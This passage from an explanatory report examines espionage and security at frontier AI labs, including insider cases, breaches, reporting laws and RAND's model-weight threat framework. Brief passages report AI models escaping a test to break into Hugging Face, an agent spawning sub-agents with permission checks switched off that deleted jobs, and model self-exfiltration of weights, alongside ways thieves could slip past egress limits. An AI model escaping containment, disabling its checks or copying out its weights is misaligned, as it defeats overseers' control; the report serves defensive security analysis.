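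The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's entire bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether it would do so even if he set bond at $10 million, and said the offer seemed like a blank cheque. On October 19 he found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear for trial and ordered him held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

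On November 24 Tse changed his mind and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with Alfozan paying half and three old friends guaranteeing the rest. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. He was deciding whether an eavesdropping charge justified keeping Alfozan in jail, not whether Alfozan was a spy.

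Prosecutors asked the court the next day to jail him again, and it set a hearing for December 3. In their motion, which contains the most serious allegations so far, they say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, the latest from September 2026, including at least one meeting attended by representatives of a foreign government. They say investigators also found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), a local report. Alfozan's lawyer says he is obeying his release conditions and is not a flight risk.

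Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication that he took model weights, source code or customer data. Both statements can be true, because many valuable documents fall outside those categories. OpenAI found the device quickly, but if the account of the recordings is right, a good deal of audio had already left its offices by then.

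### Was he recruited?

Some of the evidence suggests the man was working for himself. An intelligence service can normally supply a recorder, and is unlikely to want its source to design one through his wife's chatbot account or leave the spare in a bag with his ID. The remark about his stock suggests he was considering a career move. He might have wanted the recordings to impress a future employer, to start a company or to trade on what he heard.

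His contacts with Saudi officials, however, are some evidence of intelligence recruitment, though weaker than the headlines imply. Prosecutors say that he also exchanged messages with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry. In May 2026 the royal told him that "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" and he answered "100", apparently in agreement. That is ordinary job recruitment by a country that wants AI engineers and can pay them. A message asking what OpenAI's executives were discussing, or a transcript sent to Riyadh, would be stronger evidence that he was recruited as a spy. If he built the live-listening feature, it could have let someone else hear the meetings, and its connection records might show whether anyone did.

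The consulate's offer is also weak evidence that Alfozan was a spy. Saudi diplomats helped pay bail for a student charged over a fatal hit-and-run in Oregon in 2016, a case that didn't involve secrets. The student cut off his monitor and disappeared the next year, which strongly supports the argument that Alfozan might flee.

News coverage has conflated the two arguments. Prosecutors alleged Saudi backing in arguing that he was a flight risk, but a hurried reader would take the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) to mean that Riyadh backed the bugging. Moon's headline calls him "allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government", which also goes further than the charge. Prosecutors have not named a foreign government or person for whom he made the recordings. For now the case fits best under employees acting alone, though a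 single message showing that he made them for someone else could change that.

### Approaches from outside: Nvidia and Palantir

An intelligence service with no one on its target's payroll can send someone to befriend an employee, as may have happened to the Google engineer whom a woman approached at a gym. Reports from November 2026 about Nvidia's chief executive and a woman named Alice Huang allege something similar at a much higher level. Nvidia is not a frontier lab, but its chief executive knows a great deal about what the labs are buying and when.

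Anonymous officials allege that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. The chief executive and China's foreign ministry dispute this, and prosecutors have charged no one.

"Asset" can mean a trained agent who takes orders and money, or an acquaintance from whom an intelligence officer sometimes gets gossip, perhaps without her realising who he is. The officials may have intercepted messages that would show which, if either, is true here. Until they produce some, outsiders cannot tell whether she had a link to an intelligence service, or whether she sought or obtained any of Nvidia's secrets. The denials do not settle much, because a man who had been successfully cultivated would also believe that his companion was not a spy. Nvidia's own inquiry could at least establish what company information she could have seen, but a company investigating its chief executive is in an awkward position,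 and Nvidia has no way to find out what happened inside a Chinese ministry.

In the Palantir case, the government has made its accusation publicly. A Russian has been charged with stalking the company's employees, and if the FBI is right, he was a recruited agent with no inside access. Following employees can show an intelligence service where they live, whom they meet and which of them might be open to bribery or blackmail. It can also be meant to frighten them or to prepare an attack.

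The FBI says that Moscow recruited, directed and paid him. If proved, those facts would establish a state's role, so this is a much stronger allegation than any made about Saudi Arabia in the OpenAI case. But it is still unproved, and a stalking conviction alone would not prove the Russian government's involvement, because stalking is a crime regardless of who pays for it.

### Applicants who are somebody else

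Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined.

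Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in such filings, because shareholders may sue over an omission, so most of these warnings are poor evidence that anything has happened. This one is stronger evidence because Anthropic stated as fact that such people had already targeted it, and misleading investors about that would be risky. But in that sentence Anthropic did not state how many there were, what nationality they were, or whether any were hired.

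North Korea is an obvious suspect because it runs the best-documented scheme of this type. A North Korean programmer, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job using an American's stolen identity. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there plugs it in and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad, so the company's logs show an American internet connection. Most of the wages go to the North Korean state. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona, to 102 months in prison. The Justice Department said the scheme placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

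Most of these workers want a salary, and AI companies pay very well, but the same access can be used for theft. In a case announced in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that a member of one such scheme had reached export-controlled technical files at a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. The contractor is an AI firm only in a loose sense, and the case does not show that a North Korean worker has got inside a frontier lab. Anthropic's fake applicants could equally have been ordinary fraudsters with invented CVs.

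False identity is probably the easiest of the three routes to block. A lab can insist on meeting new engineers in person, checking their faces against their identity documents, and handing over their laptops at the office. These checks would not have stopped Alfozan, who gave his real name and work history.

### Guarding against one's own staff

The labs have started to behave more like defence contractors. According to Constantin's summary of a *Financial Times* report, which was based partly on a person familiar with each company's plans, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. It has separate private and public meeting rooms, with different access rules. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees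 cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need advance approval to visit.

Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also have former intelligence officials on their boards or advisory councils. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. The labs have not published figures that would show whether these security measures work, such as how often a test team succeeds in stealing something.

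Vetting helps against false applicants and people with debts or a criminal past, but it covers only a recruit's past, and someone who was honest when hired can start stealing in their second year. Compartments, which restrict each secret to the people who need it, limit what any insider can take, whoever the insider is working for. They would have helped at OpenAI, where it seems no lock enforced the rule keeping Alfozan out of the conference room. Locks and similar physical security are cheap and do not require anyone to guess at an employee's loyalties.

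Monitoring requires guessing, and even an excellent system will flag mostly innocent people when few employees steal. If a hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are stealing, and its monitoring catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag four or five thieves and about 50 innocent people. More than nine in ten of those under suspicion will be innocent. Alfozan's searches for meeting rooms and calendars look damning alongside a hidden recorder, but on their own they would look like an attempt to book a room.

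Much of the harm depends on how the lab treats those 50 people. If investigators question them openly, colleagues learn to avoid anything unusual, including reading about other teams' projects, even though much research depends on that. If investigators watch them in secret, staff who find out will trust the company less. The warning signs of theft also overlap with those of whistleblowing, because an employee gathering evidence of a safety problem also copies documents and talks to outsiders. To keep its staff's confidence, a lab needs a reporting channel that the insider-risk team cannot access.

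Foreign-born staff are likely to bear more of this than others. A monitoring team that treats relatives abroad, trips home and calls from foreign officials as warning signs will flag immigrants far more often, even if they steal no more than anyone else. Many of a frontier lab's most important staff are immigrants. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, roughly as many as had earned it in the United States. Foreign governments do pressure their citizens through family at home, so a lab cannot sensibly ignore the risk. But it can offer help to engineers who report being approached, and fewer will report it if doing so puts their jobs in doubt.

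## Break-ins to lab networks

Network intruders get into a company's computers without permission, for example by exploiting a software flaw, logging in with a stolen password or tricking an employee into running malware. Ding was an insider and did not need to break in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people entitled to open a file do not break the main federal hacking statute by opening it for a bad reason, so prosecutors usually charge insiders under other laws.

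Accidental leaks belong in neither category. In March 2026 Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The OECD's incident entry, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), covers this mistake alongside an unrelated accusation of copying, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the leak for a theft by Chinese hackers.

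### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, in an article republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two anonymous people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI had not confirmed the breach at the time and that the hacker is not thought to have obtained training data or algorithms.

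This is only partly reassuring, because a forum where researchers discuss what works is a good place to find algorithmic secrets. Outsiders don't know what the posts said, so they can't judge how much a rival would have learned.

Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law-enforcement body. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they believed that the intruder was acting privately and knew of no link to another country's government.

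That belief may have been correct, but the FBI was better placed to check it. A company can see which internet addresses and tools an intruder used, but the FBI can also demand records from the providers behind those addresses and look for the same tools in other cases. A hacker with no ties to a government could also sell stolen information to one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI and later wrote the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, sent the board a memo after the breach. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information, and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said he did not leave because of his security concerns. In the memo he warned about what a state could do, which is not evidence that a state was behind this breach.

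### The phishing emails of May 2024

A year later a suspected Chinese group tried to break in by email. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut inside would have displayed a list of ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st RAT, a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely, take screenshots and copy data.

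OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside organisation whose security team had spotted it. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the company's security systems stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate accounts. The hackers had also emailed some employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally protect. OpenAI says all the attempts failed.

Proofpoint's *Security Brief* had described the same campaign in 2024 as aimed at AI experts in universities, companies and government. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name. The hackers asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought they were probably after unpublished information about generative AI.

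The evidence against the Chinese government is thin. SugarGh0st is a variant of an older tool typically used by Chinese-speaking hackers, and researchers had found traces of Chinese in earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no further evidence for the attribution and would not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary" based on the assessment of its unnamed source. OpenAI also banned ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure, which helps connect the activity to one group but does not show who employs its members.

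Proofpoint also notes that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of May 8, 2024, on US plans to restrict Chinese access to AI. Proofpoint first saw the malicious file that same day, so the hackers had very little time to react to the report, though they may already have known that restrictions were coming.

### Criminals, suppliers and poisoned software

The publicly known break-ins of 2026 mostly came through supply-chain attacks, in which hackers plant malicious code in a free software package that thousands of developers install. The code collects passwords and access keys from the developers' machines. The attackers may not have set out to target an AI lab.

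In May 2026, such an attack on TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, reached two employee devices at OpenAI. The hackers took a limited amount of credential material, but OpenAI found no evidence that they accessed user data, according to Memeburn's *OpenAI code security issue* (2026). The news site PixelMind AI reports that OpenAI replaced the certificates that prove its applications are genuine.

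The same campaign hit the French developer Mistral AI. A group called TeamPCP took about 450 code repositories. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that they contained proprietary source code and training data. Mistral traced the problem to a developer's device and denied that the hackers had compromised its hosted services, user data or research environments. According to TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, the group wanted $25,000 for the files and threatened to release them for free if nobody paid within a week. These reports don't attribute either break-in to a government, but a foreign intelligence service could have bought the files through a middleman at that price.

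Labs also depend on the security of their suppliers. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach that came through LiteLLM, a library for connecting applications to AI models. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. The hackers may have obtained up to four terabytes of data, including information about the labs' secret projects, according to gentic.news' *Mercor AI Data Breach Exposes 4TB via LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that hackers auctioned the data. It adds that Google blamed hackers linked to North Korea for one of the largest attacks in the same wave. That attribution does not cover the Mercor breach.

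A skilled break-in isn't necessarily the work of a state. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken in and moved through its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the intruder was a set of its own models that had escaped from a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

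### What CrowdStrike counted

The US security firm CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58 percent of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against technology companies from April 2025 to March 2026 to hackers linked to China. Articles about Chinese hacking of AI labs are more likely to cite this statistic than any other.

The figure leaves out criminals, who carried out 65 percent of the intrusions in which a person operated by hand inside a technology company's network. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that China accounted for 58.5 percent of the state-sponsored cases, North Korea for 22, Iran for 14.6 and Russia for 4.9. Just 41 intrusions, split 24, 9, 6 and 2, would produce those percentages, though the real total may be far larger.

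CrowdStrike also left out Famous Chollima, its name for a North Korean group that places fake remote workers in technology companies, because the group's volume would have skewed the data. The group accounted for 47 percent of all state-sponsored "interactive" (hands-on) intrusions. That figure and China's 58 percent cannot share a base, since they add up to more than 100 percent. A CrowdStrike podcast note describes the 58 percent as a share of interactive intrusions too. If that is right, including the group would cut China's share to about 31 percent and raise North Korea's to about 59 percent. It is reasonable to keep fake employees out of a count of break-ins, because their employers give them logins, but anyone who quotes the 58 percent should mention the exclusion.

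Technology companies also include far more than AI labs. CrowdStrike's category covers hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting, and the firm did not identify the companies attacked, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). Chinese hackers can also have motives unrelated to AI. One group CrowdStrike describes went after mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government correspondence, and Chinese hackers also break into technology suppliers to reach their customers.

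CrowdStrike, which sells security software, makes a stronger claim in its marketing than in its analysis. Its press release is titled "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but in its blog post the company says only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", an inference from China's industrial strategy. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the report as a smear. The count is decent evidence that Chinese groups often hack the technology industry, but it doesn't measure how often they attack frontier labs or how often they succeed.

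### Which thefts a lab must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft could also lead to a reportable incident if the stolen model later contributed to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

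When a lab discovers that somebody has copied its weights, it does not have to report the theft, because nobody is likely to have been hurt yet. It could have to report it later if the copy injured someone and the lab found out, but the lab cannot monitor a stolen copy.

New York came close to a stricter rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a safety incident as an event showing an increased risk of critical harm, and listed the "compromise or release of model weights" as a possible cause, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A lab might therefore have had to report a theft before anyone was hurt. An amendment negotiated with legislators then added California's condition of death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

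New York still has the shorter deadline. It runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Reports under both laws are exempt from public-records requests, and the insurance publisher IRMI describes New York's rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader reporting duty, mainly for the federal government to adopt, that would cover any unauthorised copying of weights out of a lab.

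| | California | New York | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Not law |
| Weight theft to report | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | A government agency |
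| What the public gets | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Anonymised annual report from 2028 | No access to individual reports |

All three cover weights but not algorithmic secrets, so none would have required OpenAI to disclose the 2023 forum breach. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that AI developers have no comparable duty to tell the public about safety incidents. Investors may force some disclosures, because a listed company that hid a theft large enough to affect its share price would risk a lawsuit.

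### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of someone stealing a model's weights by breaking into a lab's network. Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023, after Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted it on a public forum. The leak became known because the leaker published the files, which a spy would have no reason to do.

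The lack of a known case is stronger evidence that no theft has happened if thefts usually become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen such weights at 20 percent. If victims or agencies detect half of all thefts and 30 percent of the detected thefts become public, then only 15 percent of all thefts become public, and the lack of a known case should lower the estimate to about 17.5 percent. If 90 percent of all thefts became public, it should lower the estimate to about 2 percent.

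The known cases suggest that thefts and break-ins at AI labs can stay hidden for a long time. The OpenAI breach became public about 15 months after staff were told of it at a meeting, and only because two people talked to a newspaper. Google did not notice Ding's uploads for a year and a half. Model weights are large files, so a lab should be more likely to detect their theft, though no more likely to disclose it.

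There are some reasons to doubt that anyone has stolen model weights. US officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. A proven theft of weights would be a much graver charge, but officials might withhold it to avoid revealing how they knew. The copying also suggests that those companies lack the weights, since with them they could generate as many answers as they liked on their own computers. But an intelligence service could have a copy and not share it with commercial developers.

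Claims that a theft must have happened are no better supported. After members of a Discord group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, a security expert told Fortune that "it's already been breached by China", according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. The expert inferred a Chinese break-in from weak security. The Discord group only used the model, which does not require having its weights.

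## Theft of model weights: how the threat is modelled

No theft of model weights from an AI lab is publicly known, though one may have gone unnoticed, so labs have to plan their defences without a past case to learn from. They do this with a threat model, which sets out what is worth stealing (the asset), who might try to steal it (the attacker), how they could get it (the route) and what would happen if they succeeded (the consequence).

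A lab that says the weights of an unreleased model are secure has told outsiders very little unless it names the attacker it has in mind. A criminal gang will probably get in through a stolen password or unpatched software, and the lab can expect a ransom demand. A foreign intelligence service might also bribe an engineer, tamper with hardware, or use zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered. It would not demand a ransom and might run the model in secret for as long as it was useful.

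### RAND's attackers, routes and levels

Most discussions of weight security start from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people at frontier AI companies and six government information-security specialists. One co-author, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*, so he has a commercial interest in labs taking the subject seriously.

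RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The categories describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in two of them. Its routine intrusions are OC4, while an operation that puts its best people and tools on a single target is OC5. For each category, RAND defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop attacks in that category. Each level includes everything in the levels below.

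| Level | Attack it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Two-step login, access logs, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Several people's approval for access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
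| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

RAND defines SL5, the highest security level, more cautiously than the other four. It says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

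Insiders first appear at SL3. A lab that had reached only SL2 would have no planned defence against an employee like Ding, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. It puts them in the same category as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. An engineer bribed by a foreign state fits the scheme badly, since they have an employee's access and can also get the state's tools and advice.

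RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, in nine classes. Four classes are ordinary computer security:

- running unauthorised code on the lab's machines
- stealing or guessing login details
- breaking the system that checks permissions
- going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server

The others are attacks on the AI software itself, unusual ways of reaching data (such as wiretaps, or reading the faint signals that electronics give off), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people, such as bribing or blackmailing someone or placing an agent in a job. Physical attacks range from planting a device to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 routes, though mostly against targets other than AI labs. Strong defences against one class do not make up for weak defences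 against another, because a thief needs only one route that works.

The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed with each route against an average technology company. They rated eight routes as out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A lab that plans only for criminals can unknowingly leave those eight undefended.

These scores are pooled expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed most about what states can do, and states are the attackers that matter most here. Many of the national-security specialists said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, although the specialists were well placed to know.

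A score for one attempt also understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Slowing down a terabyte

Model weights are large, so labs can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave their networks. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte, would fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it out at 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a decent home connection, would take about 22 hours. At one megabit a second, it would take about 93 days.

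Connections in data centres are much faster than either. At ten gigabits a second, the same terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer, and the thief may have finished before anyone reads the first alert. A cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, extends the transfer to weeks or months, giving staff and monitoring software time to detect it.

The cap is workable because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model writes a million tokens a second for all its customers together, at four bytes each, or 32 megabits a second. A thief who used the whole line to send out the weights would need nearly three days, during which no customer would get an answer. Hiding the weights in one percent of the traffic would take about 289 days.

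RAND's experts nevertheless argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought incredibly useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups can be right about different parts of the network. A limit on the line that carries answers to customers interferes little with normal work. But a lab also has to send each new model to the data centres that will run it, and researchers move whole copies between clusters of machines. If the lab exempts those transfers, a thief will try to disguise the theft as one of them. At SL4, RAND wants the limit built into hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set only in software.

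A thief can also shorten the transfer by storing each parameter in half a byte, which loses some quality but cuts the time from 93 days to about 46. Using ten separate leaks of one megabit a second, each small enough to escape attention, would cut the original 93 days to about nine. Someone who can reach the machines can avoid the network by copying the terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive.

Egress limits also do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A 20-page description of a training method might take up 100 kilobytes, which can be sent in less than a second even at one megabit a second. A lab whose limit worked perfectly could still lose the kind of information that OpenAI's staff discussed on the forum a hacker reached in 2023. In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested that the law should require large developers to hire or assign testers to attack their own defences,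 and that the tests should cover algorithmic secrets and insiders as well as weights. It also supported trials in which government agencies run or help run the tests.

### Could one theft erase a country's lead?

Some advocates of tighter security argue that a rival state could wipe out a country's lead in AI by stealing one set of weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Lock Down the Labs* is an early statement of this argument, which depends on four premises that are each open to an objection.

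RAND thought in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect model weights on an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A state able to steal the weights might still not try, because even the strongest states run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time and must choose between labs and other targets, such as foreign armies and governments. If the transfer takes a long time, the lab also has a chance to interrupt it.

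However, the temptation to steal weights is probably growing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected theft to become more attractive as labs close off easier ways of getting a model's abilities without its safeguards, according to a security blogger's reading of the document, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation both make theft more attractive in this way.

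A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, but running one copy takes few of them. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, the capacity of Nvidia's H200, hold about 1.1 terabytes, just enough for the illustrative model. They fit in a single server, which any large state can obtain. But having more chips is part of the American lead, and stealing weights doesn't change that. A country short of chips could use a stolen model to help a few teams of hackers or weapons designers, but would struggle to offer it to a whole economy or to run thousands of copies as researchers.

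**The weights stay valuable for long enough.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a Chinese thief would usually gain at most that much time. If the copy took 93 days to get out, a quarter to a half of that lead would be gone before the thief had all the weights. The blogger at rud.is, in a passing remark, considers GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If that were right, Mythos 5 would hardly be worth stealing, but the opinion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's estimate.

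A defender of the argument can reply that an intruder who stays in the network can also take the next model, and that a model stolen before its release is worth more than one already on sale. A few months also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. Because the lead is short, losing even six months of it would matter to a country that wanted to use the time for safety.

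**The thief can build on the weights.** A thief who has only the weights lacks the methods for building the next model, according to RAND's later study. But the thief can train the stolen copy further, use its answers and reasoning to train another model, and use the copy to do AI research. How much the copy helps with research depends on how good the model is at it, so this premise gets stronger with each generation of models. It is strongest for a thief who also takes the methods.

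The argument requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 24 percent chance. It would be safer to claim that theft would shorten the lead, not erase it.

RAND is mainly concerned about misuse, which is a reason to protect weights even if this argument fails. A thief with one server can remove a model's safeguards and use it for hacking or for work on weapons, no matter who is ahead or for how long. This concern requires only the first premise and a small part of the second, and it applies to criminals and terrorists too.

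### Where the labs say they stand

Most large developers have publicly made some commitment to protect model weights. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' safety policies. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection.

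Anthropic gives the most detail about whom it is trying to stop. It protects its more capable models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and its May 2025 report sets out the threat model behind the standard, covering attackers, assets and attack routes. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the standard's scope from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attempts by activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The scope also included state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques, but excluded state attackers who use novel methods and insiders who are sophisticated or state-compromised.

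Whether an insider falls within the scope depends on their skill and backing. Ding's copying and pasting would presumably count as a basic insider risk and be covered, but the same copying by an engineer trained and equipped by a foreign intelligence service would fall outside the scope.

According to the essay, Anthropic probably falls short even of this narrower promise, because "corporate espionage teams" must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of those companies run the data centres that host Anthropic's models, so a rogue team there might have physical access to the machines. Someone at Anthropic replied online that their impression was that the company did meet the standard, including against partners' employees who can touch the machines but have no permission to read the weights. They added that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners'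 controls. Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter, such as the results of a test theft.

According to rud.is, Anthropic's risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with chains of novel zero-days as of August 2026, and the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them. Admitting this to customers and investors is awkward, which makes the claim more credible about Anthropic itself, but the company knows less about its competitors' defences.

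The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run that blocks all others, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six. Hiding weak points from attackers is sensible, but it also leaves readers unable to tell whether the bandwidth limit exempts anything a thief could imitate.

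An accident described in the same report suggests that some of these defences have gaps. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many computing jobs. Nobody stole anything, but Anthropic found out because of the deletions, so it might not have noticed a thief who deleted nothing. Anthropic says it has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

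RAND's categories all describe human attackers, but Anthropic has since added the model itself. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the lab and continues to operate by itself. The August edition accordingly lists weight security among the measures that restrict Anthropic's models when its staff use them. Limits on outbound data work the same way whether a spy or a model is sending it.

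Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its security recommendations. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Under RAND's definitions, SL2 is not meant to stop insiders or organised crime, and SL4 is not meant to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Google DeepMind did not recommend SL5 for any model. It also pointed out that strict security at one lab does society little good if another lab with an equally capable model leaves its weights exposed. This is true, but it also gives any lab an excuse to wait for the others.

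OpenAI describes its security controls but does not say which attackers they are not meant to stop. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires a set of security measures for any model that reaches "High" capability. If a model approaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what adequate security would be. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent lists access controls, monitoring, hardened infrastructure and controls on outgoing data. Any sensible lab would have these, and they are compatible with anything from SL2 to SL4, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI thinks it could stop a foreign intelligence service.

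The labs wrote these promises themselves and can revise them. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026, so a commitment quoted elsewhere may come from an outdated version.

### A training run postponed

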